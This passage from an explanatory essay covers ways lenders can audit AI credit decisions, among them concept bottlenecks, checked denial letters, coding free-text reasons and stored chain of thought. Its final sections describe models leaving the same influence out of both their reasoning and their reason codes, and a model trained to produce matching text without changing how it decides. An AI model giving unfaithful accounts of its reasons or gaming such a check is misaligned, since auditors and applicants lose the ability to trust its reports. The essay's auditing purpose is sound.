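No list of concepts is long enough to cover everything a model needs to write text. When Sun and colleagues built a concept bottleneck for text generation, they added a second group of unnamed units to carry the information the concepts miss. Koh and colleagues had suggested such a side channel for incomplete lists, but noted that it may also carry information about the named concepts, so correcting a concept may not fully correct its effect on the output.

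Sun and colleagues tried to prevent this by training the unnamed units so that a classifier couldn't recover the named concepts from them. They then switched on one concept, such as "sport", and checked whether the model wrote about it. With this training, the model did so 85% of the time for four news topics and 76% of the time for 14 encyclopedia topics. Without the training, the figures were 52% and 21%, so the unnamed units had largely determined the topic.

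The training removes only listed concepts from the channel. A lender's model could still pass an applicant's religion through the unnamed units, because religion isn't on the list. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats such channels as a direct route for leakage, and notes that accuracy can fall substantially without them.

Even a very long list of concepts doesn't remove the need for a residual channel, which carries whatever the list leaves out. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* describes a language model with about 33,000 named concepts and another 100,000 that the model found during training, and it still has a residual channel.

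An unnamed channel has one advantage over an "other" box. If *f* is a weighted sum, a program can calculate how much of each decision came through the channel, without relying on anyone to tick a box. A lender could then send every denial with a large unnamed share to a person. But the calculated share can be too low, because missing information may pass through the named concepts instead. When Mahinpei and colleagues added a spare unit for their missing concept, the unit didn't reliably learn it, and the named concepts kept leaking.

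### Computed codes in a written letter

Where a full bottleneck is impractical, a lender can combine a list with prose. For example, it can compute the codes from the model and have a language model turn them into a letter, like the denial letters described at the start.

The writer didn't make the decision, so the letter contains no self-report. The writer can still confabulate by adding a reason or reversing the direction of a factor, and fluent rewriting can drop details that help a reader predict the model's decisions. A program can check each claim in the letter against the computed values before the lender sends it. Printing the codes and figures above the text would let the applicant check the claims too.

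The explanations will still leave out some reasons if the lender computes only feature effects. In the school example, the writer also needed to know that a strict cut-off was the likely reason for the flag. A lender could have the program add a fixed line about the cut-off whenever most of the leading features point toward approval.

### An "other" field that someone reviews

Another option is to keep the list open. Staff or a model can write in a reason under "other", and a reviewer regularly turns common entries into new codes.

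This works slowly if few people use the field. Suppose a missing reason is behind 20 of a lender's 10,000 denials a year, and staff write it in for four of them. If the reviewer needs ten similar entries to justify a new code, the lender takes two and a half years to add it, and in that time sends 40 notices with a false code.

When an officer or a language model chooses a listed code or "other", that choice is a self-report. The reviewer therefore has to investigate a sample of the decisions given specific codes, as well as those marked "other", because the missing reasons are mostly hidden under the specific codes.

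The advice from Parisini and colleagues suggests a faster check. A lender could train one model to predict its past decisions from the listed facts alone and another to predict them from the whole file. If the second is much more accurate, something outside the list is probably influencing decisions, even if nobody has written it in. The comparison doesn't identify the missing reason, but the lender can look for it by first reading the applications where the two models' predictions differ most.

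### Sorting free text into codes

A lender can also let the decider write freely and sort the text into codes afterwards. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* tested whether such codes carry real information, though it concerns shoppers rather than AI decisions. Ninety-four women in India rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy each of three sunscreens, then explained their ratings.

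The researchers built the list from the explanations, merging similar remarks into seven codes such as price, safety and trust in the evidence. Each code took the value +1 if it favored buying, −1 if it counted against buying and 0 if it played no part.

They also removed labels such as "intends to buy", which would have predicted the ratings well only by repeating them.

A model that predicted ratings from the shoppers' backgrounds and the products was off by 0.863 points on average. Adding the codes reduced the error to 0.625. The shoppers' explanations therefore contained information that their backgrounds and the products didn't. But the shoppers wrote them after giving the ratings, so some may have been justifying a number they had already chosen.

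The researchers then had a language model choose the codes from a shopper's background and the product description, without seeing the explanation or the rating. On 30 difficult cases, the average errors were:

| Codes given to the prediction model | Average error |
|---|---|
| From the shopper's own explanation | 1.28 |
| None | 1.76 |
| From another shopper's explanation, chosen at random | 1.85 |
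| Chosen by the language model | 2.28 |

The language model's codes were worse than no codes at all. Only 21% of the reasons it named matched those the shopper had given, mostly because it repeated the product's selling points. One shopper doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect the skin, but a model working from the description could easily count them as an attraction. A lender that had a language model reconstruct an officer's reasons from the loan file would risk the same mistake.

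Sorting free-form explanations into codes makes the reasons countable and lets an auditor add codes later, so it handles coverage gaps better than a fixed list. It doesn't address confabulation, because the explanations are still self-reports. A second coder can check the sorting, but to check an explanation itself, an auditor has to change the facts it cites and rerun the decision, which is possible with a model but not with a shopper.

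### Codes on the notice, reasoning in the file

Finally, the lender can have a language model choose codes for the notice and store the model's chain of thought for investigations. Auditors can count the codes quickly and read the longer text only for cases that look wrong. The chain of thought may also reveal a reason that has no code.

Here the chain of thought and the reason code are both self-reports. If the chain of thought is mostly about an applicant's neighborhood and the code is "length of employment", the mismatch is a good reason to investigate. A match is much weaker evidence, because the same model wrote both and could have omitted the same influence from each, as models sometimes did in the hint experiments.

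An auditor can test cases where the model's codes match its reasoning by rerunning a random sample, once with the cited fact changed and once with an uncited fact, such as religion, changed. The lender should also avoid rewarding the model in training for such matches, because the model could learn to produce matching text without changing how it decides. The auditor would then lose the mismatches that now show which cases to investigate.
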